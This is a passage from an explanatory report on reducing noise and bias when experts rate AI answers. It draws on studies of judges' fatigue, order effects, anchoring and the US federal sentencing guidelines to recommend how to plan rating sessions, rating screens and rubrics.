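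Fatigue could also make judgments less consistent without changing the average. In the Canadian refugee appeals discussed earlier, Norris found that judges' rulings were more inconsistent when their workload was high. The evidence on time of day is mostly indirect. Meier and colleagues cite studies in which students did worse on tests later in the day and judges ruled more harshly when short of sleep. Heyes and Saberian reported in 2019 that judges were less lenient on hot days, but other researchers dispute this, so the finding is a poor basis for planning a panel's work.

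### Leaning against the previous decision

An item's rating may depend on the item rated just before it as well as on its place in the queue. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found that asylum judges are less likely to grant a claim if they have just granted one, and that loan officers and baseball umpires show a similar tendency not to repeat their previous decision. The researchers attribute this mainly to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that chance evens out over a short run, so that a coin is "due" to land tails after three heads. Similarly, a judge who expects a mix of strong and weak claims may feel after a few grants that a weak one is due.

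A contrast effect could produce a similar pattern, because a mediocre answer may look worse straight after an excellent one. The gambler's fallacy depends on the verdict the rater just gave, while contrast depends on how good the previous answer was. If other raters have scored the previous answer, a developer can use their average as a measure of its quality to tell the two effects apart.

The Israeli parole judges, by contrast, were more likely to grant parole if they had just granted it to the previous prisoner. Each decision may have influenced the next, but the pattern would also appear if similar prisoners came before them in groups. Randomly ordering the cases in a rating project removes this ambiguity.

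Pairwise comparisons don't prevent the problem. A rater who has chosen the left-hand answer four times in a row may start to favour the right-hand one, even if the software has randomised the positions.

### The order of information within a case

In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) gave six summaries of real criminal cases to 40 Polish judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defence attorneys and 40 people without legal training. Half of each summary suggested guilt and the other half suggested innocence. Participants read the halves in one order or the other and rated the suspect's guilt from 1 to 10. The researchers then converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

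The half presented last had more influence on ratings. Judges' ratings were on average 0.14 higher (a little over one point on the original scale) when the incriminating half came second. The difference was 0.12 for prosecutors, 0.08 for attorneys and 0.21 for people without legal training. It did not vary significantly between groups, so the experiment provides no firm evidence that legal experience reduces the effect of order.

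For half of the cases, participants also rated the suspect's guilt after reading the first part. This made their final rating more extreme in the direction of the second part. Someone who had first rated the suspect "probably guilty" moved further towards innocence after reading the exonerating evidence than someone who had read the first part without rating it. Anchoring would have had the opposite effect, pulling the final rating towards the first one.

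The participants read the cases at home, so the researchers couldn't check that they followed the order. But both effects reappeared when psychology students read the same cases under supervision. Evidence from other settings is mixed. Bergus and colleagues found that family doctors gave more weight to later information, but Heard and colleagues found no order effect using a different format for the same kind of task.

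A developer can't reorder a conversation between a user and a model, but can reorder the background that many rating forms add, such as a medical history or an extract from a policy. If the form always puts the reasons for concern last, it may push every rater towards finding harm. A noise audit would miss this bias, as it would miss framing effects. To detect it, the developer can vary the order of the background between raters and compare the scores. If only the final score matters, it is also safer not to ask for a score after each turn of a long conversation.

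### Raters who contradict themselves

Courts rarely decide the same case twice, so their records contain little evidence of how often a judge contradicts their own earlier decisions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such contradictions in two existing datasets of ratings by non-experts. PRISM contains scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains scores for how harmful various requests are.

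In PRISM, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate answer about burying a geocache. A third gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

These examples come from 44 cases in which the question, the reply and the model were identical but the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the cases for that difference, so the cases show that large reversals happen but not how often. In a broader count, 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) had gaps of at least 15 points, but the replies were identical in only 65 of the 136. In the rest, the person may have had good reason to score the replies differently. Even identical replies can deserve different scores if the conversations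 leading up to them differ.

Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers from people who have no opinion on the question. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions were only weakly correlated from one time to another. Few people have a view on how good a greeting is, but a psychiatrist probably has one on a reply to a suicidal person. The 14 cases that the researchers call "constructed preferences" are a better guide to expert ethical ratings. Several considerations applied in these cases, and the person may have weighed them differently each time. The neutral reply about Kanye West, for instance, could seem either balanced or evasive.

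Wording had a similar effect in PluriHarms. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The panel's average also changed, from 80 to 65, so the wording produced bias as well as noise.

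#### The 18.6% figure

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Here, however, "inconsistent" does not mean that a rater gave two scores to the same item. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random selection of that rater's scores.

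A low ratio means that a rater gives similar scores to everything on a theme. But prompts about self-harm can range from a request for safety advice to a request for a method, and a rater who carefully distinguishes between them may get a high ratio. Removing raters with high ratios may therefore remove some of the most careful people on the panel.

Keeping only raters with below-median ratios would also make the panel stricter. These raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than raters above the median, so the panel's average would rise by about 6.6 points. That shift alone would change some verdicts. In simulated panels of five, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when all the raters had low ratios, and for 11 when all had high ratios.

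Neither demographic nor psychological characteristics predicted the ratio well, so a developer could not use them to screen raters in advance.

### Planning the sessions

#### Order

Each rater should get the items in a different random order. Suppose scores fall by 0.02 points with every item as raters tire. If everyone rates 51 items in the same order, every rater scores the last item one point lower than if it had come first. Different orders turn this shared bias into noise, which averages out over several raters.

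With an even number of raters, the developer can do better by pairing them and giving one rater in each pair a random order and the other the exact reverse, so that the first item for one is the last for the other. In the example, every item's average then falls by the same half point, so a steady drift no longer affects how the items compare.

#### Length and breaks

None of these studies establishes how long an expert can rate AI answers before the ratings get worse. The parole judges took their morning break after an average of about eight cases and their lunch break after about eleven more. At six minutes per case, those sessions lasted roughly 45 to 70 minutes. An hour is therefore a reasonable first limit, and the developer can adjust it once there are data.

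Glöckner's simulation also gives a reason to control how sessions end. If raters can see the next item before deciding whether to continue, they may leave long or difficult items for later, and these will collect at the start of sessions. The software should hide the next item until the rater commits to rating it. It should also log the time of each rating, any skipped items, each item's position in the session, and the time since the rater's last break.

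#### Hidden repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and its repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. A rater must score at least 190 to 400 items to reach that number, so a smaller project would have to repeat a larger share. In the study of 360 mental health answers, repeating 5% would have given each psychiatrist 18 repeats.

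That is enough to measure a panel's consistency but hardly enough to rank its members. If the differences between first and second scores follow a bell curve, an estimate of occasion noise² from n repeats has a relative standard error of about √(2/n), which is 33% for one psychiatrist with 18 repeats and 19% for three psychiatrists together.

A gap of 20 items may be too short for a memorable case. In their experiment with students, Wojciechowski and colleagues changed the names in the criminal cases and waited three weeks before showing them again, but many participants still recognised them. Someone who remembers a case may repeat the earlier answer, so estimates of occasion noise from hidden repeats will tend to be too low. It helps to choose less distinctive items, leave several weeks between the two ratings, and ask raters at the end of the project whether they recognised any items.

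The developer can also use repeated items to test the limit on session length. Some items can appear early in both sessions, and others early in one session and late in the other. If scores for the second group differ more between sessions, the sessions are probably too long.

#### Testing for dependence on the previous rating

The simplest test for order effects starts by subtracting from each score the other raters' average for that item and how far the rater usually scores above or below the others. If the items were in random order, the remainders should be unrelated to what came before.

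| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Remainders rise or fall steadily through the session | Fatigue, practice or a changing standard |
| They are lower after an item that other raters scored highly | Contrast |
| They are lower after the rater's own high score, whatever the item deserved | Gambler's fallacy |
| Neighbouring remainders are similar | Mood, or a standard that drifts |

Subtracting a rater's own average creates a small negative correlation between consecutive scores even if the rater does nothing wrong. With n ratings it is −1/(n − 1), or −0.05 for 21 ratings, so only a more strongly negative figure suggests that the rater is compensating for the previous score. The standard error of a correlation is about 1/√m for m consecutive pairs of ratings, so it takes about 400 pairs to distinguish a correlation of −0.1 from chance. Most projects will have to pool data across raters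 to get that many.

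## Choosing what numbers and suggestions raters see

A rating screen often shows a number before the rater has chosen one, such as a colleague's score, a model's draft score or the starting position of a slider. This number can act as an anchor, pulling the rater's judgment towards it. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the best-known demonstration, in which Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky used a wheel of fortune that showed either 10 or 65. People said whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. Estimates averaged 25 after a 10 and 45 after a 65, according to The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*. The 55-point difference on the wheel therefore moved the average estimate by 20 points, or 36% as much.

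### Why a number might pull a judgment

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. A second explanation, called selective accessibility, is that people first consider whether the anchor could be right, which brings supporting facts to mind. A judge who considers a five-year sentence will think of the facts that make the crime worse. People may also assume that whoever supplied the number had a reason for it. A fourth explanation, called scale distortion, is that the anchor changes which number seems to express a person's opinion of the case, but not the opinion itself.

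None of these explanations is settled. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) think other researchers' experiments have already refuted selective accessibility. They also tested the first explanation in four preregistered studies with 898 people. If people adjust step by step, those with less time should stay closer to the anchor, but time pressure made no difference.

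The explanations for anchoring matter to a developer who collects written reasons along with scores, because the reasons should be unaffected if anchors only distort the scale. According to *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, Chapman and Bornstein found that larger compensation claims led to larger awards without making the injury seem worse. But Englich cites the same experiment, along with another, as evidence that larger claims made the defendant seem more likely to have caused the injury. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that an anchored rater's comments are independent of the anchor.

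### A journalist's question and loaded dice

In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) tested whether irrelevant numbers affect the sentences legal professionals choose. The table gives the sample sizes and effects that Bystranowski and colleagues list for three of the experiments. The effect, d, is the difference between the average sentences after high and low numbers, in standard deviations.

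| Source of the number | Low and high numbers | Participants | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A journalist's question | 1 or 3 years | 42 | 0.83 |
| A prosecutor's demand described as random | 3 or 9 months | 39 | 0.71 |
| A prosecutor's demand set by loaded dice | 3 or 9 months | 52 | 0.80 |

In the first experiment, a journalist asked whether the sentence for a rape would be higher or lower than a given number. Sentences were 32% longer after the higher number, according to The Law Project. The second and third experiments concerned a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. Judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience took part in the second. In the third, junior lawyers threw dice themselves and wrote the result on their questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand. Although 79% said afterwards that this demand was irrelevant to their decision, those who threw the higher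 number gave longer sentences.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, a computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded a sentence of either 12 or 34 months. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that judges who heard the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, again about 36% of the difference between the two demands.

These samples are small, and the 95% confidence intervals for all three effects in the table start barely above zero. The procedure may also have exaggerated the effect, because participants were generally required to say whether the number was too high or too low before they chose a sentence. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, object that no real judge has to answer this question, and that the effect can disappear without it. They cite an experiment in which a spectator shouted a sentence. Bystranowski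 and colleagues do list two very different effects for that experiment, 0.92 and 0.16.

Mussweiler and Englich reported a related finding, that numbers affect estimates even when they appear too briefly for people to notice them. Röseler, Schütz and colleagues repeated the experiment twice with much greater statistical power and found no effect (*Evidence against subliminal anchoring*). This is a reason not to rely on one group's results, though it doesn't refute the courtroom experiments, where everyone saw the number.

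### Which anchors have good support

Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies of legal decisions with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of whom were legal professionals or law students. The average effect was 0.58 for an anchor compared with no anchor, and 0.91 for a high anchor compared with a low one. Correcting for small or null results that probably went unpublished reduced these figures to 0.40 and 0.62.

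Legal training gave little protection against anchoring, just as philosophical training gave little against framing. In comparisons between people who saw an anchor and people who saw none, the effect was 0.49 for legal professionals and 0.64 for laypeople, a difference that could be due to chance. Irrelevant anchors had nearly as much effect as relevant ones (0.52 and 0.59).

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects from all fields, seems to contradict the last result. The average effect was large (0.825, on a scale almost identical to d) and remained large after correction for publication bias. But effects were smaller or absent when the numbers were random, were seen only by chance, or measured something else. For example, a comment on the LessWrong post *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* says that a replication with a much larger sample found no effect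 of an incidental number in the surroundings.

Much of the conflict comes from the word "irrelevant". Bystranowski and colleagues apply it to a sentence suggested by a journalist and to damages awarded on a television show. Both come from the wrong source but still look like answers to the judge's question. The dice experiment is harder to reconcile with the larger meta-analysis, so the effect of openly random numbers is less certain.

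The strongest evidence therefore concerns numbers that look like possible answers to the rater's own question, on the same scale, such as a colleague's score or a model's draft score. A developer has little reason to hide an item's identification number or a progress counter, since neither looks like an answer.

### Two demands in one case

Judges usually hear a sentencing demand from each side. Imhoff and Nickolaus gave 475 German law students a detailed file on a man who had killed another with a bottle in a bar. The students read the prosecution's and the defence's demands, in either order, and chose a prison sentence. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and didn't ask the students to evaluate the demands first.

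| Prosecution and defence demands (months) | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 and 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 | 14.1 and 21.1 |
| 153 and 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 | 26.7 and 26.3 |
| 153 and 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 | 30.9 and 28.4 |

In one experiment, each extra month the prosecution demanded added about 0.29 months to the sentence, and each extra month the defence proposed added about 0.37. Which side spoke first made no difference. Englich had reported that judges gave lower sentences when the defence spoke first, but this later experiment is better evidence because it was large and preregistered.

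The first and last rows have the same midpoint, 90 months, and similar average sentences, but the sentences were much more spread out when the demands were far apart. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that some students adjusted from the high demand and others from the low one. The same pattern would appear if every student averaged the two demands but the weights varied from student to student. Either way, conflicting numbers created noise that a comparison of the averages would not have shown.

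The students may have been right to consider the demands, since both came from lawyers who knew the case. A rater may likewise have good reason to trust a colleague's score. But a developer who pays for a second opinion wants to know what the second expert thinks, and a score that partly repeats the first is less useful for that.

### When an anchor creates noise and when it creates bias

In the wheel of fortune, the computer science student's demands and the German experiment, each change in an anchor moved judgments by roughly a third as much. Suppose that this also holds for ratings, so that

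final score = ⅔ × rater's own score + ⅓ × displayed score.

Two raters judge an answer on a scale from 0 to 10. The correct score is 4.5, and on their own they would give 3 and 6.

| Displayed score | Rater A | Rater B | Average | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Both see 9 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2.25 | 1 | 3.25 |
| A sees 0, B sees 9 | 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 0 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
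| Both see 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When both raters see 9, they agree more, which a noise audit would record as an improvement, but their scores are further from the truth. When they see very different numbers, the average stays correct in this example but the disagreement grows. Displaying an accurate score reduces the error, but the developer would need to know it was accurate.

Different anchors don't always add noise. If the displayed numbers are unrelated to the raters' own opinions, the new noise² is

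(4 × original noise² + variance of the displayed numbers) / 9.

Showing raters numbers increases the spread of their ratings only if the numbers vary more than five times as much as the original ratings do. Otherwise the numbers pull the ratings slightly closer together, although they add no information about the answer.

Shared anchors can also inflate the intraclass correlation (ICC). Suppose the real differences between answers have a variance of 1 and noise² is also 1, so the ICC is 0.50. Raters then all see the same random number for each answer, and each rater moves a third of the way toward it. If these numbers have a variance of 4, the variance between answers becomes 4/9 + 4/9, noise² falls to 4/9, and the ICC rises to 0.67. Half of the variance between answers now comes from the random numbers. High agreement among raters who all saw a suggestion is therefore weak evidence that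 the suggestion was good.

### Applying this to a rating screen

#### Colleagues' scores

If three raters score an answer and the second and third both see the first one's score, the first rater's opinion counts for 5/9 of the panel's average instead of 1/3. If the raters are equally noisy, that average is about as precise as one from two and a half independent raters.

People may not notice this influence. In a 2005 experiment that Englich describes, defence lawyers recommended longer sentences for the defendant when the prosecutor had demanded a longer one. None said they had tried to accommodate the prosecutor. When judges then saw both figures, the prosecutor's demand influenced them mainly through the defence's recommendation. A reviewer who is supposed to catch a first rater's mistakes may similarly pass them on.

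Anchoring may also help explain why *PRBench*'s experts accepted colleagues' criteria more readily than they agreed on how to apply them. The reviewers saw finished criteria, so their approval doesn't show that they would have chosen the same ones.

#### A model's suggestions

A model's draft score usually anchors all the raters to the same number. If the model scores confident-sounding answers one point too high and raters move a third of the way toward its score, the panel's average for those answers rises by a third of a point, and adding more raters doesn't correct it. If the model is closely related to the one in training, the model in training is also rewarded for matching its own preferences.

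Written drafts raise a similar problem. The physicians in *ClinAlign*, for example, revised a language model's rubrics instead of writing their own. They may have left parts unchanged because those parts were good, or because accepting them was easier than replacing them. To find out which, the developer can ask some experts to write rubrics for the same questions without seeing a draft.

Studies of prison sentences and general knowledge questions give only a rough idea of how strongly a suggestion affects ratings of AI answers, so the developer should measure the effect directly. For each item, the screen can show the model's score raised by one point to a random half of the raters and lowered by one point to the other half. The difference between the two groups' average ratings, divided by two, is how far ratings move for each point of change in the displayed score. If they move by a third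 of a point and have a standard deviation of 1.5, about 80 ratings in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The ratings from this test should stay out of the training data.

#### Sliders and pairwise choices

A slider that starts in the middle could pull ratings towards the middle or push them away from it. In one of the 2025 studies by Röseler and colleagues, 290 people estimated the distance between cities by clicking on a line, with an arrow marking the anchor. Raising the anchor by 100 km lowered their estimates by about 56 km. In the two studies where people typed their answers, estimates moved towards the anchor, which is the usual effect. It is safer to show an empty line with no handle until the rater clicks, which also prevents an untouched slider from being mistaken for a deliberate score.

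Another of these studies asked 60 people to choose between two answers to a counting question. A numerical hint had no significant effect, but the study fell short of its planned 100 participants and could have missed a moderate effect. It is also weak evidence that raters making pairwise comparisons would be unaffected by seeing that a model prefers answer 1, because that recommends a choice directly.

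#### The scale and worked examples

Jurors who set punitive damages have to express their outrage in dollars, with no upper limit. Kahneman and colleagues proposed in 1998 that jurors largely agree on how outrageous the conduct was and how severely to punish it, but that their dollar amounts vary widely because they have no shared standard for what counts as a large sum. A rubric writer who can deduct any number of points for a dangerous recommendation has the same problem. Choosing from a few described levels, such as "minor", "serious" and "disqualifying", avoids it.

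A bounded scale doesn't remove anchoring, however. In Bystranowski and colleagues' meta-analysis, the effect was larger on bounded scales than on open ones when researchers compared an anchor with no anchor (0.79 vs. 0.54), but smaller when they compared high and low anchors (0.75 vs. 1.07). A limit can also act as an anchor. Robbennolt and Studebaker found that high caps on punitive damages made awards larger and more variable than having no cap.

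Worked examples in the instructions are deliberate anchors, meant to give raters a common standard. All raters should see the same examples, because different ones could produce level noise. The examples should also cover the whole scale. If every example earns a 4 or a 5, the panel may agree well on scores that are all too high.

### Collecting a blind first rating

Warning raters about anchors is not enough. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, part of an online record of replications, lists a replication that found evidence against any benefit from a warning, although it concerned anchors that people had produced themselves. Picking resistant raters is not practical either. In Röseler, Weber and colleagues' *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, a meta-analysis of more than 50,000 estimates, most tests of who is prone to anchoring were very unreliable.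 Nor does confidence indicate resistance, since experienced criminal lawyers felt surer of their sentences than less experienced colleagues but were just as easily anchored. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* links incentives and debiasing methods to smaller effects, so training may help somewhat.

It is more dependable to hide the suggestion until the rater has committed to a score:

1. The rater reads the answer, enters a score and a short reason, and can no longer change them.
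2. The screen shows the colleague's or model's suggestion.
3. The rater may enter a second score and explain any change.
4. The dataset keeps both scores, with the suggestion and the time of each.

The first score is the one to use for measuring noise and, by default, for training. The second may be better when the suggestion points out something the rater missed, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and the explanation helps identify those cases. But giving a first score doesn't necessarily make the second less susceptible to the suggestion. In the Polish study of criminal cases, giving a first rating made people react more strongly to later evidence.

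If the purpose is to catch oversights, the screen can show the model's reason without its score. Englich reports an experiment in which the prosecutor's demand changed the sentences but the quality of the defence's arguments did not, even though participants could tell strong arguments from weak ones. A number next to a reason may therefore influence raters more than the reason does.

A developer who thinks the model's scores are accurate can still use them without showing them to raters. Adding two thirds of the expert's blind score to one third of the model's score gives the same result as the anchored raters gave in the example, but the developer chooses the weights and can change them if the model turns out to be wrong.

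## Writing guidelines and rubrics

Raters who can't see each other's scores aren't influenced by them, but may still apply different standards. The obvious remedy is to write the standard down. Frankel proposed this for sentencing, and the American federal courts have since tested it on a large scale. Judges had to follow detailed Sentencing Guidelines from November 1987 until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Researchers can therefore compare sentences from before the Guidelines, while they were mandatory, and after they became advisory.

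### From the facts of a crime to a sentence

The Guidelines work much like a rubric with points. The judge works out an offence level from 1 to 43 and a criminal history category from I to VI. Together these select one of 258 boxes in a grid, each of which gives a sentencing range in months, as Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) explain in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*.

Suppose a man kidnaps someone at gunpoint while on probation, then pleads guilty early. He once served a two-year prison sentence for another crime. The calculation below uses the base level and history points from *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013).

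| Fact | Effect |
|---|---|
| Kidnapping | Base offence level 32 |
| Used a gun | +2 levels |
| Pleaded guilty early | −3 levels |
| **Offence level** | **31** |
| Earlier sentence of more than 13 months | 3 history points |
| On probation at the time | 2 history points |
| **Criminal history (5 points)** | **Category III** |
| **Range** | **135–168 months** |

Two judges who agree on all of this can still give sentences 33 months apart. By law, the top of a range can exceed the bottom by at most 25% or six months, whichever is greater. If one judge finds that the man never used the gun, the offence level drops to 29 and the range to 108–135 months, so the two sentences could be as much as 60 months apart.

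While the Guidelines were mandatory, judges could leave the range for two main reasons, and by the mid-1990s they did so in roughly three cases in ten. In nearly 20% of cases, the prosecutor asked for a lower sentence because the defendant had helped to convict others. In another 10–12%, the judge found that the case was unusual in a way the Guidelines had not adequately considered.

### Before and after 1987

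Anderson and his co-authors used data from 26 court offices that assigned cases at random. In 1986–87, two judges in the same office typically differed by about 17% of the average sentence, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, they differed by about 11%, or 3.9 months. Because the average sentence rose from 29 to 35 months, the gap shrank by a third as a percentage but only by a fifth in months.

The Guidelines may not have caused all of the drop in differences between judges. Congress had introduced severe mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, which also left judges less choice. About half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 did not fall under the Guidelines, because the crimes were too old or the Guidelines faced a constitutional challenge. When Anderson and colleagues compared the same judges in 1986–87 and 1989–90, the drop was about half as large and could have been due to chance.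 Prisoners may also have gained less than the figures suggest, because before 1987 parole officials used their own grid to set release dates, which probably evened out some of the differences between judges.

*Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) allowed more time for the rules to take effect, comparing 1984–85 with 1994–95. It calculated how much of the variation in sentences came from judges' general severity and how much from their different reactions to types of crime, such as fraud or robbery. The figures in brackets express the same effects in months.

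| Source of variation | 1984–85 | 1994–95 |
|---|---|---|
| General severity, same 42 judges in nine cities | 2.32% (7.9) | 1.24% (7.6) |
| General severity, all judges in 41 cities | 2.40% (8.9) | 1.64% (9.7) |
| Reactions to types of crime, nine cities | 5.15% (11.7) | 6.94% (18.0) |
| Reactions to types of crime, 41 cities | 6.04% (14.1) | 4.80% (16.6) |

In the nine cities, the share of the variance in sentences due to judges' general severity fell by almost half, but its effect in months hardly changed. The effect in months is the square root of the product of that share and the total variance, so the figures imply that the standard deviation of all sentences rose from about 52 to 68 months. Judges' severity mattered less in relative terms mainly because sentences varied more for other reasons.

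Hofer and his co-authors prefer the percentages because sentences had become longer, and a gap of eight months matters less on a ten-year sentence than on a two-year one. That argument doesn't apply to a fixed rating scale. If a new rubric spreads the scores of good and bad answers further apart, the intraclass correlation will rise even if raters still differ by as many points as before. A developer should therefore report both the correlation and the noise in points.

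The last two rows of the table are a rough measure of pattern noise, and they show no consistent improvement. The share rose in one comparison and fell in the other, while the effect in months rose in both. Some of this is chance, since each judge had few cases of each type. But there is much better evidence that the Guidelines reduced level noise than that they reduced pattern noise, which was the larger part of the noise in the survey of 208 judges.

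#### A test that the rules could hardly fail

The Sentencing Commission, which writes the Guidelines, had found a result more favorable to them in 1991. It compared small groups of similar offenders sentenced before and after the reform. For unarmed bank robbers with earlier convictions, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentile sentences fell from 138 months to 26, according to Hofer and colleagues.

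Anderson and his co-authors object that the Commission counted offenders as similar if they matched on the factors the Guidelines use. Judges before 1987 may have had good reasons to distinguish between those offenders, so the comparison shows mainly that judges followed the Guidelines once they had to. A developer would make the same mistake by picking answers that earn the same points under a new rubric and checking whether raters now score them alike.

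Legal reform sometimes has less effect than this. Poland changed its criminal law in 2015, partly to make sentences more uniform. *A failed attempt to radically reduce inter-court sentencing disparities by legislation* (Mamak, Dudek and colleagues, 2020) compared sentences for drug possession and drunk driving in 13 cities before and after the change. The mix of punishments changed, but large differences between courts remained, even within the same city.

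### After the Guidelines became advisory

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory Guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they required judges to raise sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court made the Guidelines advisory, but judges still had to calculate the range and consider it. In December 2007, the Court loosened the rules further. *Gall* required appeal courts to defer to judges who sentenced outside the range, and *Kimbrough* allowed judges to do so because they disagreed with the Commission's policy.

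An early study by Scott covered 2,262 cases and ten judges in Boston. According to Yang's summary, the judge's effect on sentence length almost doubled after *Booker*. Where no mandatory minimum applied, the gap between lenient and harsh judges grew to more than two years. Some judges sentenced below the guideline range about as often as before *Booker* (around 16% of the time), while others increased their rate to as much as 53%.

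The share of variation that Scott attributed to judges in these cases rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, but Yang cautions that the later figure was not statistically significant and that Boston saw a larger increase than the average courthouse.

The first national study is Yang's. The published version (Yang 2014) linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges and found that disparities had doubled since the Guidelines became advisory. The 2013 version gives details for 270,334 randomly assigned cases. The table shows the effect of being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average. The last column gives the standard deviation between judges in how often they sentenced below the range on their own initiative.

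| Period | All prison sentences | No mandatory minimum charged | Sentences below the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 – April 2003 | 2.6 months | 1.6 months | 4.3 points |
| May 2003 – January 2005 (stricter appeals) | 4.0 months | 3.2 months | 3.2 points |
| January 2005 – November 2007 (after *Booker*) | 4.7 months | 2.4 months | 5.9 points |
| December 2007 – September 2009 (after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*) | 5.3 months | 3.3 months | 7.4 points |

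The first column supports the claim that disparity doubled, but half of the increase came before *Booker*, when Congress had just made it harder for judges to sentence outside the range. In cases without a mandatory minimum, essentially all of the increase came before *Booker*. This may be partly because the second period includes the months after the Supreme Court struck down similar rules in Washington State in June 2004, which put the federal rules in doubt. The last column fits the legal changes better, since judges became more alike when review on appeal was strict and less alike each time the Supreme Court loosened the rules.

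The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) covers 143,589 cases sentenced by 413 judges in 30 cities, from the day of the *Booker* decision to 2017. For each case, the Commission calculated how far the sentence was from the bottom of the Guidelines range, as a percentage. For example, a 39-month sentence is 38.1% below the bottom of a range that starts at 63 months. The Commission then averaged these percentages for each judge and compared judges in the same city. The standard deviation between judges grew from 5.8 percentage points in 2005–2007 to 7.7 in 2007–2011 and 8.3 in 2011–2017.

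Cities varied a great deal. In Chicago, the gap between the two most extreme judges grew from 31.6 to 49.5 points, although the number of judges also rose from 18 to 24, which tends to widen the gap. In Oklahoma City, it shrank from 32.1 to 6.9 points. The Oklahoma City judges became more consistent with each other even as their average sentence moved further from the Guidelines, from 0.7% below the bottom of the Guidelines range to 19.3% below it.

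#### Why the estimates differ

The studies report disparity in different units, some of which can be converted. If judges' severity follows a bell curve, two randomly chosen judges differ on average by 1.13 standard deviations. Yang's standard deviations of 2.6 and 5.3 months then correspond to gaps of about 3 and 6 months. These gaps are not directly comparable with the 4.9 months that Anderson and his co-authors found before the Guidelines existed. They counted acquittals, dismissals and probation as sentences of zero, which lowers both the average sentence and the gap, while Yang's figures cover only people who went to prison.

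The two more recent studies also leave out disagreement between judges about the facts of a case. Yang adjusts for the offence level, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission measures distance from the range, but the judge's own findings help determine the level and the range. If one judge finds that the kidnapper used a gun and another doesn't, and each gives the lowest sentence in the resulting range, both studies count them as agreeing. This is like comparing rubric raters only after accepting each rater's decision about which criteria an answer met.

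The Commission's 30-city study has no data from before *Booker*, so it shows that differences grew under advisory rules but can't show how much they grew when the rules stopped being mandatory. It also excludes about half of all cases, including those in which a mandatory minimum overrode the range. Together, the studies make it likely that binding rules reduced differences in average severity and that loosening them allowed those differences to grow again, but estimates of the size of each change differ.

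### What the rules cost

#### Discretion moved elsewhere

A prosecutor who can choose between a charge with a mandatory minimum of ten years and one with a minimum of five largely determines the sentence before the judge sees the case. In drug investigations, an undercover agent may decide how much to buy, and larger quantities raise the offence level. Prosecutors also decide whether to request a lower sentence for a defendant who cooperates. In 1994 judges granted such reductions in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in eastern Pennsylvania, according to Anderson and colleagues.

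Prosecutors may adjust their charges to the judge assigned to a case. If they charged all eligible defendants alike, judges with random caseloads would see about the same share of mandatory minimums. Yang found that the standard deviation of this share between judges was 2.3 percentage points in 2000–2003 and 3.5 after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*. One explanation is that prosecutors add charges with mandatory minimums when a case goes to a lenient judge.

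Rubrics can move discretion in the same way, from the people who grade answers to the person who chooses the criteria. A developer can measure how much that choice matters by having two experts independently write rubrics for the same questions, then scoring the same answers with both sets.

Similarly, a rubric might deduct three points for a missing crisis number "if the user is at risk". Whoever labels users as at risk then decides when that deduction can apply, so the labels need auditing as much as the scores do.

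#### Uniform treatment of different cases

Hofer and colleagues point out that many people think a judge should spare a mother from prison because she has young children, but that a childless offender guilty of the same crime might find this unfair. If the rules forbid judges to consider the children, judges will agree more, but some will think the sentence they agree on is wrong. Anderson and his co-authors warn that when the rules leave out something that matters, sentences can be unjust even if they don't depend on the judge.

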